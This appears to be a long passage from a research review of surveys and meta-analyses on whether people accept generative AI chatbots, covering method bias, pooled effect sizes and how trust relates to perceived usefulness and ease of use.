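Each remedy removes a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Take the outcome from another source | Answering habits, shared format and, for the outcome, AI-written answers | Wording overlap between the belief scales |
| Measure beliefs and outcome on different dates | Passing moods and the wish to be consistent | Stable answering habits and shared wording |
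| Use different response formats | Correlation from a shared answer scale | Everything that comes from the same person |
| Include a marker variable | A constant amount of shared method, if the marker is truly unrelated | Effects that differ between scales |
| Control the wording | Items that repeat one another | Answering habits |

Taking one of the measures from another source, usually recorded behaviour, removes the most method bias. Measuring on separate dates is cheaper, but its benefit for TAM is uncertain because only three of the 75 data sets in the analysis by Sharma and colleagues used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), for example, participants answered UTAUT items in the future tense before using a language model and in the past tense afterwards. However, the researchers averaged usefulness, ease of use and an engagement item into one score, so a change in that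 score cannot be traced to a single construct.

Changing the response format between measures takes almost no effort. *Exploring Individual Factors in the Adoption of LLMs* (2025) measured beliefs on a seven-point agreement scale and use on a six-point frequency scale. In Sharma and colleagues' data, that change is associated with a drop in the average correlation from .59 to .42. They prefer to measure use with an open-ended number, such as hours per week. The 2025 software study still measured intention on the agreement scale, so the shared format could still inflate its paths from beliefs to intention.

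A marker variable is a scale that should have nothing to do with at least one of the others. The researcher treats any correlation it shows as the product of method and removes that amount:

Adjusted correlation = (observed − marker) ÷ (1 − marker)

Researchers who did not include a marker often use one of the lowest correlations in their own table instead. Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2010), in *A Critique of the Marker Variable Technique*, compared six rules for choosing that correlation and found that they lead to substantially different conclusions. In the student survey, the lowest correlation with intention is .577, for social influence, and the second lowest is .672, for ease of use. Correcting with the lowest reduces the correlation between trust and intention from .715 to .33, and correcting with the second lowest reduces it to .13. Neither corrected figure is credible, because UTAUT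 predicts that social influence and ease of use both affect intention. The technique makes sense only with a marker the researcher chose in advance.

Wording controls work best before data collection, when researchers can run the draft items through an embedding model, find pairs from different scales that score as near-duplicates, and rewrite one item in each pair. After data collection, they have fewer options. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), two benevolence items had nearly the same meaning, that the AI "likely cares about our well-being" and that it is "sincerely concerned" about users' problems. The researchers let the errors of the two items correlate, so that their extra similarity no longer counted as evidence about benevolence.

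Comparing the answers with the text predictions can also reveal careless respondents. Arnulf and colleagues quote a 2008 proposal to treat a close match as a sign that people skimmed the questionnaire.

For a chatbot study with a small budget, the best order is to rewrite the overlapping survey items first, then ask participants to report their use as a number, and then collect that number a few weeks after measuring their beliefs.

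## What pooled studies of generative AI show for each construct

Pooling many surveys reduces random error but not the biases they share. Across meta-analyses of generative AI, usefulness, ease of use, social influence and attitude are all positively associated with intention to use it, on average. Where researchers have pooled results for trust, it correlates with intention about as strongly as usefulness does. But results vary so much between studies that the averages don't reliably predict what a new study will find.

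### Averages and new settings

The most recent evidence comes from *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026), a meta-analysis posted in July. It covers studies published in 2026 that used partial least squares. Of 151 records in Scopus, 119 met the criteria, but each of the six pooled relationships drew on only 11 to 20 studies and at most 10,819 respondents. The table gives five of the six. The coefficients are direct effects, so each depends on which other variables were in the model.

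| Relationship | All samples | Chinese samples | Other samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to intention | .33 | .27 | .37 |
| Ease of use to intention | .21 | .09 | .29 |
| Social influence to intention | .21 | .25 | .17 |
| Attitude to intention | .58 | — | — |
| Intention to self-reported use | .52 | — | — |

The average coefficient for usefulness has a 95% confidence interval of .25 to .41. This interval shows how precisely the researchers have estimated the average, and it narrows as they add studies. A prediction interval shows where the true coefficient in a new setting will probably fall, so it also has to allow for real differences between settings, which adding studies doesn't remove.

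Confidence interval = average ± 1.96 × SE

Prediction interval = average ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average. Tau (τ) is the standard deviation of the true coefficients across settings, and t is a multiplier slightly above 2 for this number of studies.

The published interval for usefulness implies a standard error of about .046. If it came from 20 studies of equal size, the standard deviation between studies (τ) is about .20 and the prediction interval runs from about −.09 to .65. With 11 studies, the prediction interval would run from about 0 to .60. Both calculations use Fisher's z, which makes the errors of correlations more symmetrical. Four of the six relationships have prediction intervals that include zero.

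Usefulness would probably still have a positive effect in a new setting. With τ at .20, only about 4% of settings would have a true coefficient below zero, but about 11% would be below .10 and about 15% above .50. A university that assumes .33 for its own students could therefore substantially overestimate or underestimate the effect.

This variation between studies is usually called heterogeneity. Its common measure, I², is the share of the variation that sampling error cannot explain, and here it was between 80% and 99%. I² can be high even when the differences are small, because in very large samples trivial differences push it towards 100%. τ measures the size of the differences.

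Some of the heterogeneity comes from differences in which predictors the models include, rather than from differences in people or products. In the student survey by Pitts and Motamedi, adding three predictors to TAM lowered the coefficient for usefulness by .28, more than the estimated τ. A meta-analysis that pools direct effects from such different models will find heterogeneity even if users everywhere think alike.

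### Usefulness

Pooled estimates of the relationship between usefulness and intention range from .26 to .56. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest, based on 30 studies from business journals with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. The table shows its correlations with intention, with prediction intervals recalculated from the published statistics.

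| Construct | Samples | Correlation with intention | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 12 | .60 | .47 to .70 | −.03 to .89 |
| Attitude | 10 | .58 | .50 to .65 | .23 to .79 |
| Usefulness | 29 | .56 | .50 to .62 | .14 to .81 |
| Enjoyment | 13 | .52 | .46 to .59 | .22 to .74 |
| Social influence | 9 | .50 | .40 to .59 | .10 to .76 |
| Ease of use | 23 | .49 | .41 to .56 | .04 to .77 |

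The confidence intervals overlap so much that the order of the constructs is uncertain. The July meta-analysis has a lower figure for usefulness, .33, mainly because it pooled direct effects instead of correlations.

It is harder to see why *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which also reports correlations, arrived at .39. Its source table explains the gap. When a study reports only path coefficients, meta-analysts often convert them with a rule of thumb. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, print the version for positive coefficients:

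r = .98 × path + .05

The rule for converting path coefficients into correlations is very inaccurate when predictors are strongly correlated with each other. In the student survey, it would convert usefulness's path of .385 into a correlation of .43, but the actual correlation is .80. It would convert trust's path of .077 into .13, but the actual correlation is .72.

The meta-analysis of college students seems to have used a simpler version that just adds .05 to each coefficient. Its largest coefficient for ease of use is .689 and its largest "correlation" is .739, and the same gap of exactly .05 appears for social influence and attitude. Without the .05, its average for usefulness is about .34, almost the same as the .33 of July 2026. The search for the earlier meta-analysis ended in May 2024, so the average coefficient among students has barely changed, although the products have changed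 a great deal.

*Faculty Acceptance of Generative AI in Higher Education* (Alotaibi, 2026) pooled ten studies with 3,006 teaching staff and found the lowest correlation between usefulness and intention, .26. If that figure is accurate, usefulness explains about 7% of the variance in intention among staff, compared with 31% among the ChatGPT users studied by Santini and colleagues. Lecturers may well differ from other users, since a tool that helps students write essays faster may not help lecturers mark them. But converted path coefficients would also give a correlation of about .26, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

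Reviews that don't formally pool coefficients also rank usefulness first. *From Prediction to Pedagogy* (Daruwala, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of students and found that usefulness was the dominant predictor. It also found no consistent match between how often researchers include a construct and how well it predicts, so a construct's popularity is a poor reason to include it in a model.

### Ease of use

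Ease of use has a direct effect of .21 in the July meta-analysis, but its average in Chinese samples is close to zero, at .09. Its correlation in the ChatGPT studies is .49, but most of that overlaps with other beliefs. The coefficient for ease of use calculated from the published correlations is .26 when usefulness is the only other predictor, and it falls to .05 when all six constructs are in the model.

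TAM predicts this pattern. *Understanding factors influencing AI adoption in education* (2025) fitted the model to 17 pooled studies and found that ease of use strongly influenced usefulness, but Gefen and Larsen reproduced the same path from newspaper articles.

Santini and colleagues report a different route. In their structural model, ease of use affects attitude (.39) slightly more than usefulness does (.35). Their own correlations don't support this. Attitude correlates at .60 with usefulness but only .42 with ease of use, and the two beliefs correlate at .53. The two-predictor formula then gives:

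Ease of use to attitude = (.424 − .598 × .532) ÷ (1 − .532²) = .15

Usefulness to attitude = (.598 − .424 × .532) ÷ (1 − .532²) = .52

Fitting a whole model at once can shift individual paths, but a shift this large would make the model fit the correlations poorly, and the reported fit is very good. The correlations are safer to reuse than the path estimates.

### Social influence and facilitating conditions

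The July average of .21 for social influence is higher than expected under UTAUT when use is voluntary. Students' use may be less voluntary than it seems, because classmates and lecturers influence what counts as acceptable.

In the meta-analysis of college students, coefficients from individual studies range from .005 in a Spanish sample of 400 to .51 in a South Korean sample of 233. In the ChatGPT data, social influence correlates at .50 with intention, but its coefficient is .03 in a model that includes the other five constructs. Much of its apparent effect seems to arise because people who find the tool useful and credible also report that others approve of it.

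The evidence on facilitating conditions is the least consistent. The same list has five coefficients under that name:

| Country | Respondents | Facilitating conditions to intention |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 503 | .58 |
| Malaysia | 406 | .08 |
| China | 226 | .06 |
| Spain | 400 | .02 |
| Saudi Arabia | 520 | −.20 |

The Polish figure is probably a misprint for .058. That study's eight predictors all have positive coefficients, which add up to 1.71. If the predictors correlated with one another by more than about .18 on average, they would explain over 100% of the variance in intention, and acceptance constructs nearly always correlate more than that. With .058 in its place, all the figures are close except the Saudi one.

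The meta-analysis combined facilitating conditions with convenience and perceived behavioural control, a person's sense of being able to do something. The combined average would be hard to interpret, because a student can have a fast connection and a paid account and still feel unable to write a good prompt. Daruwala found that the effect of facilitating conditions depends on the setting, including the ethical and institutional rules around AI. Most students can open a chatbot in a browser, so in many samples resources may vary too little for this construct to predict anything.

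### Attitude

Attitude has the largest pooled coefficient on intention, at .58, but much of its lead comes from how researchers build their models. In the ChatGPT studies, its correlation with intention is also .58. One would expect the coefficient to match the correlation if the models included few other predictors of intention.

The coefficients listed for college students fit this explanation. Attitude is the only predictor listed for three studies, two from Bangladesh and one from Oman, and its coefficients are .83, .81 and .65. In the five studies listed with other predictors as well, attitude's coefficients range from .24 to .85 and average .41.

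Researchers often model usefulness as affecting intention through attitude, which makes attitude the main predictor. When all six constructs from the ChatGPT studies are used together to predict intention, attitude's coefficient is .27, which is less than half of .58 but still the second largest. Attitude therefore adds something to the prediction, but it may be of little practical use, because "I like using ChatGPT" is close in meaning to "I intend to use ChatGPT" and doesn't identify anything a designer or teacher could change.

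### Trust as one overall score

Trust does not appear in the July meta-analysis's summary of findings. The meta-analysis of college students found only three separate coefficients for trust (.19 in South Korea, .06 in the Philippines and −.06 in Vietnam) and merged them with attitude. All three are direct effects estimated with other predictors in the model. Their average, weighted by sample size, is .09, close to the .08 in the student survey.

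Santini and colleagues use "device credibility" to mean how trustworthy and accurate people think a device's output is, so the construct mixes functional and epistemic trust. Its pooled correlation with intention, .60, is the highest in their table, but its prediction interval is also the widest and the only one of the six that includes zero.

Their structural model has no direct path from credibility to intention. It assumes that credibility works through usefulness and ease of use, which leaves the question of whether it adds anything to them untested. The published correlation table is complete enough to run that test, with these results:

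| Predictor of intention | TAM | TAM and credibility | All six constructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | .40 | .30 | .12 |
| Ease of use | .26 | .11 | .05 |
| Credibility | — | .37 | .28 |
| Attitude | — | — | .27 |
| Enjoyment | — | — | .16 |
| Social influence | — | — | .03 |
| Variance explained | 34% | 43% | 49% |

Adding credibility to TAM raises the explained variance by nine percentage points, whereas in the student survey adding trust raised it by less than one. With all six constructs in the model, removing credibility lowers the explained variance by about four and a half points, while removing usefulness lowers it by less than one. Trust, measured here as credibility, therefore passes the test of incremental validity, and usefulness barely passes.

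The two data sets differ mainly because of one correlation. Trust and usefulness correlated at .83 among the 229 students, but credibility and usefulness correlated at .49 in the pooled table. The student survey's trust items were about depending on a chatbot for help. Accuracy is easier to distinguish from usefulness than dependence is, because an accurate answer can still be useless.

Credibility's advantage in the pooled table is uncertain. Its correlation with usefulness comes from nine samples, with attitude from four and with social influence from three, compared with 29 for usefulness and intention. The few researchers who measured credibility may also have chosen settings where it matters most, such as travel advice from ChatGPT. Repeating the analysis in a single large sample would settle more than another meta-analysis.

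Zhang and colleagues pooled 65 articles on trust in AI assistants, including voice assistants, and found a correlation of .41 between trust and intention. Some of the difference between this and .60 probably comes from the conversion rule they used for studies that did not report correlations. Trust correlated about equally with product performance (.43), usefulness (.42) and social presence (.44), the sense of dealing with a social being. A single trust score therefore seems to reflect both confidence in a system's skill and a reaction to its manner.

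The boldest claim for trust comes from Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026). In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes in the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, they combined 40 studies of AI in general, with 36,403 people, and found two routes to intention:

- usefulness to trust (.75), then trust to intention (.43)
- performance expectancy to attitude (.75), then attitude to intention (.40)

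The effect of usefulness on intention is .32, the product of the two paths through trust (.75 × .43), so trust mediates all of it. The researchers conclude that usefulness still matters, but through people's feelings about AI and their relationship to it.

The two routes are hard to interpret because usefulness and performance expectancy are TAM's and UTAUT's names for the same belief. Studies based on TAM may have measured different constructs alongside it than studies based on UTAUT did, so the two routes may reflect two research traditions instead of two ways of thinking. The data are also sparse: five constructs form ten pairs, so 43 complete correlation tables would contain 430 correlations, but the researchers had 110. Few of the studies can have measured all five constructs in the same people.

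The link of .75 between usefulness and trust is also far higher than the .42 found by Zhang and colleagues or the .49 between usefulness and credibility in the ChatGPT data. When a model has no direct path from usefulness to intention, the whole correlation between them has to run through trust, which can inflate the coefficients on that path. The result is consistent with trust as a mediator, but it gives little reason to prefer that model to others.

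### China and elsewhere

In the July meta-analysis, usefulness and ease of use have weaker effects in Chinese samples than elsewhere, while social influence has a stronger one. Only the difference for ease of use (.09 in Chinese samples, .29 elsewhere) is clearly larger than chance would explain. The differences for usefulness (.10) and social influence (.08) are well within the margin of error, which would be about .18 if each group had ten studies and the coefficients varied as much as they do for usefulness.

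Other meta-analyses also find national differences, though not always the same ones. Gupta and Chauhan (2026), in *Bridging the trust gap*, pooled 40 publications on chatbots and found that usefulness had a stronger effect on trust in Western cultures, while anthropomorphism, the impression that a chatbot is like a person, had a stronger effect in Eastern ones. The meta-analysis of college students found that the effect of ease of use differed between developing and developed regions.

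Santini and colleagues tested whether Geert Hofstede's cultural scores for countries could explain the variation. Usefulness and credibility had stronger links to intention in countries with low power distance, where people are less willing to accept unequal authority, and in countries with high achievement orientation, where people value competition and success. China scores fairly high on both dimensions, so its power distance predicts a weaker effect of usefulness and its achievement orientation predicts a stronger one. The cultural explanation could therefore fit almost any finding. Santini and colleagues also warn that national averages may not describe the individuals who answered, and they had too few studies to test several of the dimensions.

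Simpler explanations for the differences between Chinese studies and others should be considered first. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so many Chinese students rate other products. The questionnaire items are translated, and a small change in meaning can alter a correlation. If Chinese studies also tend to include more predictors, their direct effects will be smaller for that reason alone. Researchers comparing countries should fit the same model, with the same predictors, in each one.

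### Who answered, and when

Most of the respondents were university students. The July meta-analysis covers higher education, and the meta-analysis of college students and Daruwala's review cover only students. Santini and colleagues included studies of tourists and shoppers, but they searched only for business, management and accounting research in English. These results provide little evidence about older people, manual workers or people who have decided not to use AI.

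Reported sample sizes can also overstate how many people were studied. The meta-analysis of college students reports a sample of 33,833, but its 27 samples add up to 10,593 people, because the larger number counts each student once for every relationship their study contributed.

Much of the data describes products that no longer exist in the same form.

| Meta-analysis or review | Studies it covers |
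|---|---|
| College students | Found by May 2024 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2015 to July 2024 |
| Gupta and Chauhan | Published by December 2024 |
| Daruwala | Found by May 2025 |
| Alotaibi | 2021 to 2025 |
| *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* | The 2026 literature |

Alotaibi's date range starts before ChatGPT existed, and Zhang and colleagues' goes back to the early voice assistants. Santini and colleagues note that most of their studies date from soon after ChatGPT's release, when novelty and curiosity may have mattered more than they do now. They expect reliability and stable trust to matter more as people build the tool into their work. If so, the coefficient for trust would rise over time, but nobody has yet pooled early and late studies separately to check.

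*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) is a meta-analysis of whether people accept AI in place of a human, covering 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with over 119,000 people. It found a small reluctance that has been shrinking, which suggests that attitudes are changing. It also looked at features of the AI rather than users' beliefs, and found that capability, role, range of expertise and human likeness all affected acceptance. Designers can change these features directly, unlike a belief such as perceived usefulness.

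Several AI-specific constructs still appear too rarely in the ChatGPT literature to pool. Santini and colleagues list perceived humanness, transparency, anxiety about AI and ethical concerns among them. *Human Technology Interaction in Generative AI*, a review of 69 publications, adds epistemic suspicion, or doubt about whether AI output should be believed. Relational and epistemic trust have not been pooled separately either, because the meta-analyses that include trust treat it as a single score, so for now the evidence on them comes from individual studies.

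## What changes when relational and epistemic trust are added

Across individual surveys that add trust to usefulness and ease of use, the two older constructs lose some weight but keep most of it, and the explained variance in intention rises by at most about four percentage points. Relational trust adds very little to models of tool use that already include functional trust. It may matter more when people decide whether to disclose personal information. Researchers have hardly tested epistemic trust alongside the older constructs.

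### The precedent in online shopping

Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) provided the model that later studies followed in adding trust to TAM. They gave questionnaires to 400 US business students and kept the 213 who had bought a book or CD online. Each answered about the last online shop they had used. The trust items covered the vendor's integrity, benevolence, ability and predictability, so the score mixes functional and relational trust. In predicting intention, usefulness had a coefficient of .40 and trust had a coefficient of .26. The model explained 61% of the variance in intention.

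The researchers did not report a model without trust, but their table of correlations is enough to calculate one. With only usefulness and ease of use, the coefficients are .49 and .33, and the model explains 57% of the variance. Adding trust raises that share by about four percentage points. Gefen and Larsen, who later compared this survey with newspaper articles, got nearly the same two coefficients.

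Trust remained in the model here partly because shoppers rated the usefulness of a website but the trustworthiness of the company behind it. These ratings can differ because a dishonest seller can have a convenient site. The correlation between trust and usefulness was .57 after correction for measurement error, compared with about .90 in the student survey by Pitts and Motamedi, where both sets of items concerned the same chatbot.

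The outcome measure also favoured trust. One intention item was about giving the vendor credit card information, and the other was about giving it the information it needs to provide good service. Both are decisions to take a risk with a company, which is more like disclosing personal information than opening a program.

Gefen and colleagues chose to study online purchases of books and CDs because these take little trust. They reasoned that if trust matters for a cheap paperback, it should matter more for a used car. Their sample made the test even stricter because it excluded people who distrusted online shops too much to buy from one.

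### Human-like and functional trust in the same model

In 2021, researchers at Michigan State University separated two kinds of trust in AI. They surveyed 640 American adults about "smart technologies", with quotas for age, gender and race. Six items on benevolence and integrity formed one factor, which they named human-like trust. This factor is close to relational trust and includes the statement that smart technologies care about our well-being. Five items on performance and reliability formed a second factor, functionality trust.

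They fitted a separate path model for each factor and found that functionality trust had a somewhat larger total effect on intention than the other factor (.42 against .36). Because the two kinds of trust never appeared in one model, this comparison cannot show whether either predicts intention beyond what the other does. The two scales correlated at .75, so much of what they predict could overlap.

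The published correlations answer the question for this sample. The table also includes the group's 2020 survey of 312 students about voice assistants and two data sets from earlier sections. Each row shows a recalculation that starts with usefulness and ease of use, then adds trust.

| Data and type of trust added | Usefulness, before and after | Ease of use, before and after | Trust | Rise in explained variance (points) |
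|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops, 2003: trust in the vendor | .49, .40 | .33, .25 | .25 | 4.0 |
| Voice assistants, 2020: trust that data are protected | .46, .42 | .29, .27 | .10 | 0.7 |
| Smart technologies, 2021: human-like | .58, .51 | .27, .25 | .14 | 1.2 |
| Smart technologies, 2021: functionality | .58, .46 | .27, .23 | .23 | 3.1 |
| Smart technologies, 2021: both | .58, .46 | .27, .23 | human-like .01, functionality .23 | 3.1 |
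| Student chatbot survey, 2026: dependability | .67, .54 | .17, .17 | .17 | 0.9 |
| Pooled ChatGPT studies, 2026: credibility | .40, .30 | .26, .11 | .37 | 9 |

Human-like trust looks like a modest but real addition to TAM when it is the only kind of trust in the model, with a coefficient of .14. When functionality trust is also included, the coefficient for human-like trust drops to .01, with a 95% interval of about −.06 to .08, while functionality trust keeps its full coefficient. A researcher who had measured only human-like trust would have concluded that people use smart technologies partly because the technologies seem to care.

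These calculations leave out attitude, which the Michigan group placed between trust and intention. Including it would lower the trust coefficients further. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and "smart technologies" covers speakers and thermostats as well as software that talks. Respondents may have had little reason to think such products cared about their well-being, although they still rated the human-like items 3.27 out of 5 on average.

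### Using generative AI as a tool

Studies of generative AI combine trust with more of the older constructs, but they rarely show what adding trust changes. Iqbal and Khan (2026), in *Navigating the New Normal*, surveyed 550 university teachers in Pakistan using a model that included usefulness, ease of use, social influence, perceived risk and trust. They describe trust as trust in generative AI content, which suggests an epistemic element, but the paper does not include the survey items.

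| Predictor of intention | Direct effect |
|---|---|
| Social influence | .26 |
| Ease of use | .13 |
| Usefulness | .13 |
| Trust | .13 |
| Perceived risk | −.12 |

Trust remains a direct predictor in this study, with an interval from .02 to .24. Its total effect is .29, which includes indirect effects through greater usefulness, greater ease of use and lower perceived risk. The highest error-corrected correlation in the study is .51, between trust and intention, so the teachers distinguished trust from usefulness.

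Iqbal and Khan's results can't show how much trust added, because they report no model without it. Their correlations also seem to be the ones the model implies rather than those in the teachers' answers. For example, the printed correlations of social influence with trust, usefulness, ease of use and risk are all exactly zero. Recalculating from the correlation table would largely return the model's own assumptions.

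The strong result for social influence fits UTAUT if these employees felt that their universities expected them to use AI. Iqbal and Khan expected the effect because they consider Pakistani society collectivist. Their survey covered one country, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

Trust appears far more important among software developers. *What Needs Attention?* (2025) found a coefficient of .49 from trust to intention. Functional value, the practical benefits of the tool, had a path of .14 to trust and no direct path to intention, so its whole effect on intention is .14 × .49, or .07. This low figure results from the model's design and does not show that developers are indifferent to practical benefits. Trust was the only belief about the tool itself with a direct path to intention. The other predictors were motivations, confidence in using computers and tolerance of risk.

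*What Drives User Intention to Continue Using Conversational AI?* (Al Mamun, Ntsweng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 288 people about functional and emotional values. Both predicted the intention to keep using conversational AI, but functional values were the stronger predictor. Emotional value is broader than relational trust, since a person can enjoy a conversation without feeling cared for, but the ranking matches the one in the smart-technology data.

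*Motivational determinants of continuance usage intention* (2025) took its constructs from research on why people stay in relationships. In a survey of 446 Americans, satisfaction with ChatGPT and the amount people had invested in it predicted commitment, and commitment predicted the intention to keep using it. The perceived quality of alternatives did not significantly affect commitment. However, commitment does not have to mean attachment, since people can be committed to a product because it holds their files and they know how it works.

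In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, the overall score on the trust scale, which includes warmth and care, had a coefficient of .31 for how often people reported using AI and .18 for how many purposes they reported using it for. Adding the trust score raised explained variance in the number of purposes by three percentage points. The baseline included background variables such as age and education but not usefulness, so usefulness may account for some of that rise.

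### Disclosing personal information

Niu and Mazhar (2026), in *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI*, provide the most detailed evidence on an outcome other than use. In January 2025, they surveyed 1,034 users of text-based generative AI in China, with regional quotas, about their willingness to give the system personal information, including sensitive data and private details.

The study measures perceived empathy, which is close to relational trust, with three statements that generative AI can understand, value and respond to the user. Its "trust" scale covers whether the system is believable, credible, trustworthy and accurate, so it mainly measures epistemic trust. The paper describes its model as an extended TAM, but it measures neither usefulness nor ease of use. The nearest substitute is perceived autonomy, which includes an item on completing tasks capably and efficiently.

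The table shows how the coefficients change as predictors are added. The first three rows are recalculated from the published correlations, and the last row is taken from the published model.

| Predictors of willingness to disclose | Autonomy | Empathy | Credibility | Privacy concern | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, empathy | .35 | .37 | — | — | 37% |
| The same and credibility | .29 | .23 | .29 | — | 42% |
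| Autonomy, empathy, privacy concern | .17 | .18 | — | −.57 | 60% |
| All four | .16 | .14 | .10 | −.54 | 60% |

Credibility adds five percentage points without privacy concern and about half a point with it. Empathy adds about three points to autonomy and credibility, and about one point to all the others. Empathy therefore does better here than human-like trust did for smart technologies, though neither result is large.

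How much these trust measures matter depends on whether trusting the system reduces privacy concern. If it does, holding privacy concern constant removes part of the effect of trust. Iqbal and Khan assume this in their model and found a path of −.46 from trust to perceived risk. Niu and Mazhar's model includes no path between trust and privacy concern, although the two correlate at −.55. With such a path, the total effect of credibility could be as high as .29.

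The privacy concern measure may also overlap too much with the outcome. One of its items is about thinking twice before giving personal information to generative AI, which is nearly the same as being unwilling to disclose it. This overlap probably explains some of the coefficient of −.54.

The empathy scale has a more basic weakness. Judging from the published loadings, its three items correlate with one another at only about .30. That implies a reliability of about .56, although the paper prints .71. Correcting the correlation between empathy and credibility for measurement error then gives:

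.591 ÷ √(.56 × .73) = .92

The published error-corrected figure is .816. At .92, the data can't reliably show whether feeling understood or believing the answers makes people more willing to disclose. The item about AI responding to the user likely contributes to the low reliability, because a chatbot responds to everyone, whether or not it seems to care.

### Seeking emotional support

Of the outcomes covered here, using a chatbot for a personal problem has the thinnest evidence, although relational trust would be expected to matter most there. *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025) compared people who were unwilling, undecided and willing to use chatbots for social anxiety. Trust rose across the three groups, and willing people scored .73 higher than unwilling ones. Willingness accounted for 13% of the variance in trust.

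In the student chatbot survey, trust and intention shared about 51% of their variance. The gap between this and the anxiety result suggests that trusting a chatbot is less closely linked to wanting its help with anxiety than trusting a study tool is to wanting to use it. Someone may trust the chatbot and still prefer a friend or therapist, or not need help. Part of the gap comes from measurement, since three categories record less detail than an average of several ratings.

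The social anxiety study tests trust without measuring usefulness, so it can't show whether usefulness would account for the result. For people who want comfort, usefulness and relational trust may be hard to tell apart even in principle, because a chatbot that seems to care is providing part of what they came for. Usefulness items about productivity would keep the two scales statistically distinct, but they would measure the wrong benefit.

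People also start with less trust in this area. Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) found in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* that participants trusted AI more in insurance and healthcare than in personal relationships. A short narrative about the system made little difference.

### Accepting a factual claim

Epistemic trust should be best at predicting whether people accept an answer as true, but acceptance studies almost never use this as an outcome. They measure whether people intend to use a chatbot, and someone may use one every day to draft emails without believing anything it says about history. Consistent with this, a Korean survey of ChatGPT users found that trust significantly predicted the intention to continue using it among people who used it to find information, but not among those who used it for creative work.

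This finding is useful to anyone deciding whether to measure trust. In a sample that mixes both kinds of user, the coefficient for trust would be an average that describes neither group. The finding also fits the strong results for credibility in the pooled ChatGPT studies, some of which concerned travel advice.

*Epistemic Trust in Generative AI and the Reshaping of Professional Judgment* comes closer to measuring how acceptance affects people. It reports a survey of 420 university teachers of English in China. Teachers with more epistemic trust in generative AI reported more reshaping of their professional judgment (.48). More reshaping was associated with more moral stress (.49), which was associated with less professional development (−.41). The product of the three path coefficients is −.095.

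According to the abstract, epistemic trust ultimately undermines professional development through this route. But epistemic trust also has a direct positive path to professional development of .35, and the two routes together come to about .25. On these figures, teachers who trust AI more report more development overall, with some loss through stress. The model includes no acceptance constructs, and usefulness could plausibly explain part of the direct path, since teachers who find AI helpful may both trust it and feel they are developing.

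*Trust and truth in the post-truth era* predicts trust in AI-generated content from the AI literacy, attitudes and critical inquiry of 207 students. Like the study of language teachers, it leaves out usefulness and ease of use. There is no direct test of whether epistemic trust adds anything to TAM for this outcome.

### Why ease of use fades

Ease of use usually has a small direct effect on the intention to use chatbots. A common explanation is that conversation takes little learning, so ease no longer influences the decision. Another is that nearly everyone now rates chatbots as easy to use, so the ratings vary too little to predict anything. Both explanations imply that the plain correlation between ease of use and intention should have fallen over time, but it shows no steady decline in the four surveys with usable correlations.

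| Survey | Ease of use with intention | Ease of use with usefulness | Usefulness with intention | Direct effect of ease of use in TAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops, 2003 | .67 | .70 | .72 | .33 |
| Voice assistants, 2020 | .50 | .46 | .59 | .29 |
| Smart technologies, 2021 | .66 | .67 | .76 | .27 |
| Chatbots for study, 2026 | .67 | .75 | .80 | .17 |

Ease of use has almost the same correlation with intention in three of the surveys, but its direct effect falls from .33 to .17. The drop comes mainly from usefulness, whose correlation with intention rises from .72 to .76 and then to .80, so it accounts for more of what ease of use would otherwise have predicted. Usefulness also correlates more strongly with ease of use in the 2026 survey than in the 2003 one (.75 against .70). These differences don't establish a trend over time, because the products and samples differ and only the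 2003 correlations are corrected for measurement error.

The ceiling explanation can also be tested numerically. If the spread of ease ratings halved and nothing else changed, a correlation of .67 would fall to about .41. Ease ratings in the 2021 student survey show no sign of a ceiling. They averaged 3.65 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of .98, close to the figures for usefulness (3.74 and .91). A ceiling remains possible in other samples, including the pooled ChatGPT studies, where the correlation is .49. Researchers could check by publishing the mean and standard deviation of each scale, but few meta-analyses collect these figures.

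A more likely explanation is that the ease-of-use items mean something different for a chatbot. One standard item in the Michigan surveys is about whether it would be easy to get the technology to do what the person wants. For a spreadsheet, that concerns menus and commands. Typing a request to a chatbot is easy, but the answer may not be good, so the item comes close to measuring usefulness.

Pitts and Motamedi suggest a related reason why trust predicts ease of use. Students who distrust a chatbot check its answers or keep it for low-stakes tasks, and checking makes the chatbot more work to use. The usual ease-of-use items, which cover learning and operating a system, would capture this only indirectly. A scale for the effort of checking answers might therefore predict intention where the usual scale doesn't, particularly when mistakes matter.

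The link from ease of use to trust seems to have weakened too. Gefen and colleagues argued that an easy-to-use website shows customers that the vendor has invested in them, and found a significant path from ease of use to trust. For the developers in *What Needs Attention?*, that path was .02. Chatbots look much alike, so users can infer little about a company from an easy interface. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), ease of use correlated with students' overall trust at .44, but its coefficient was .12 and not significant in a model that included perceived expertise, risk and other beliefs.

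Ease of use still has some effect in models that include an indirect path for it. In the American study of commitment to ChatGPT, user-friendliness increased satisfaction and investment, which in turn increased commitment. Dropping ease of use from a questionnaire because its direct path is small would hide these indirect effects.

### The study that would answer the question

No published study appears to model functional, relational and epistemic trust together with usefulness, ease of use and social influence. *Human Technology Interaction in Generative AI* describes research on acceptance and research on cognitive responses, including epistemic trust, as parallel, weakly connected streams. The review began with 3,842 records and kept 69 publications, which had to contain at least one concept from each stream. A study of usefulness and general trust could qualify without measuring epistemic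 trust.

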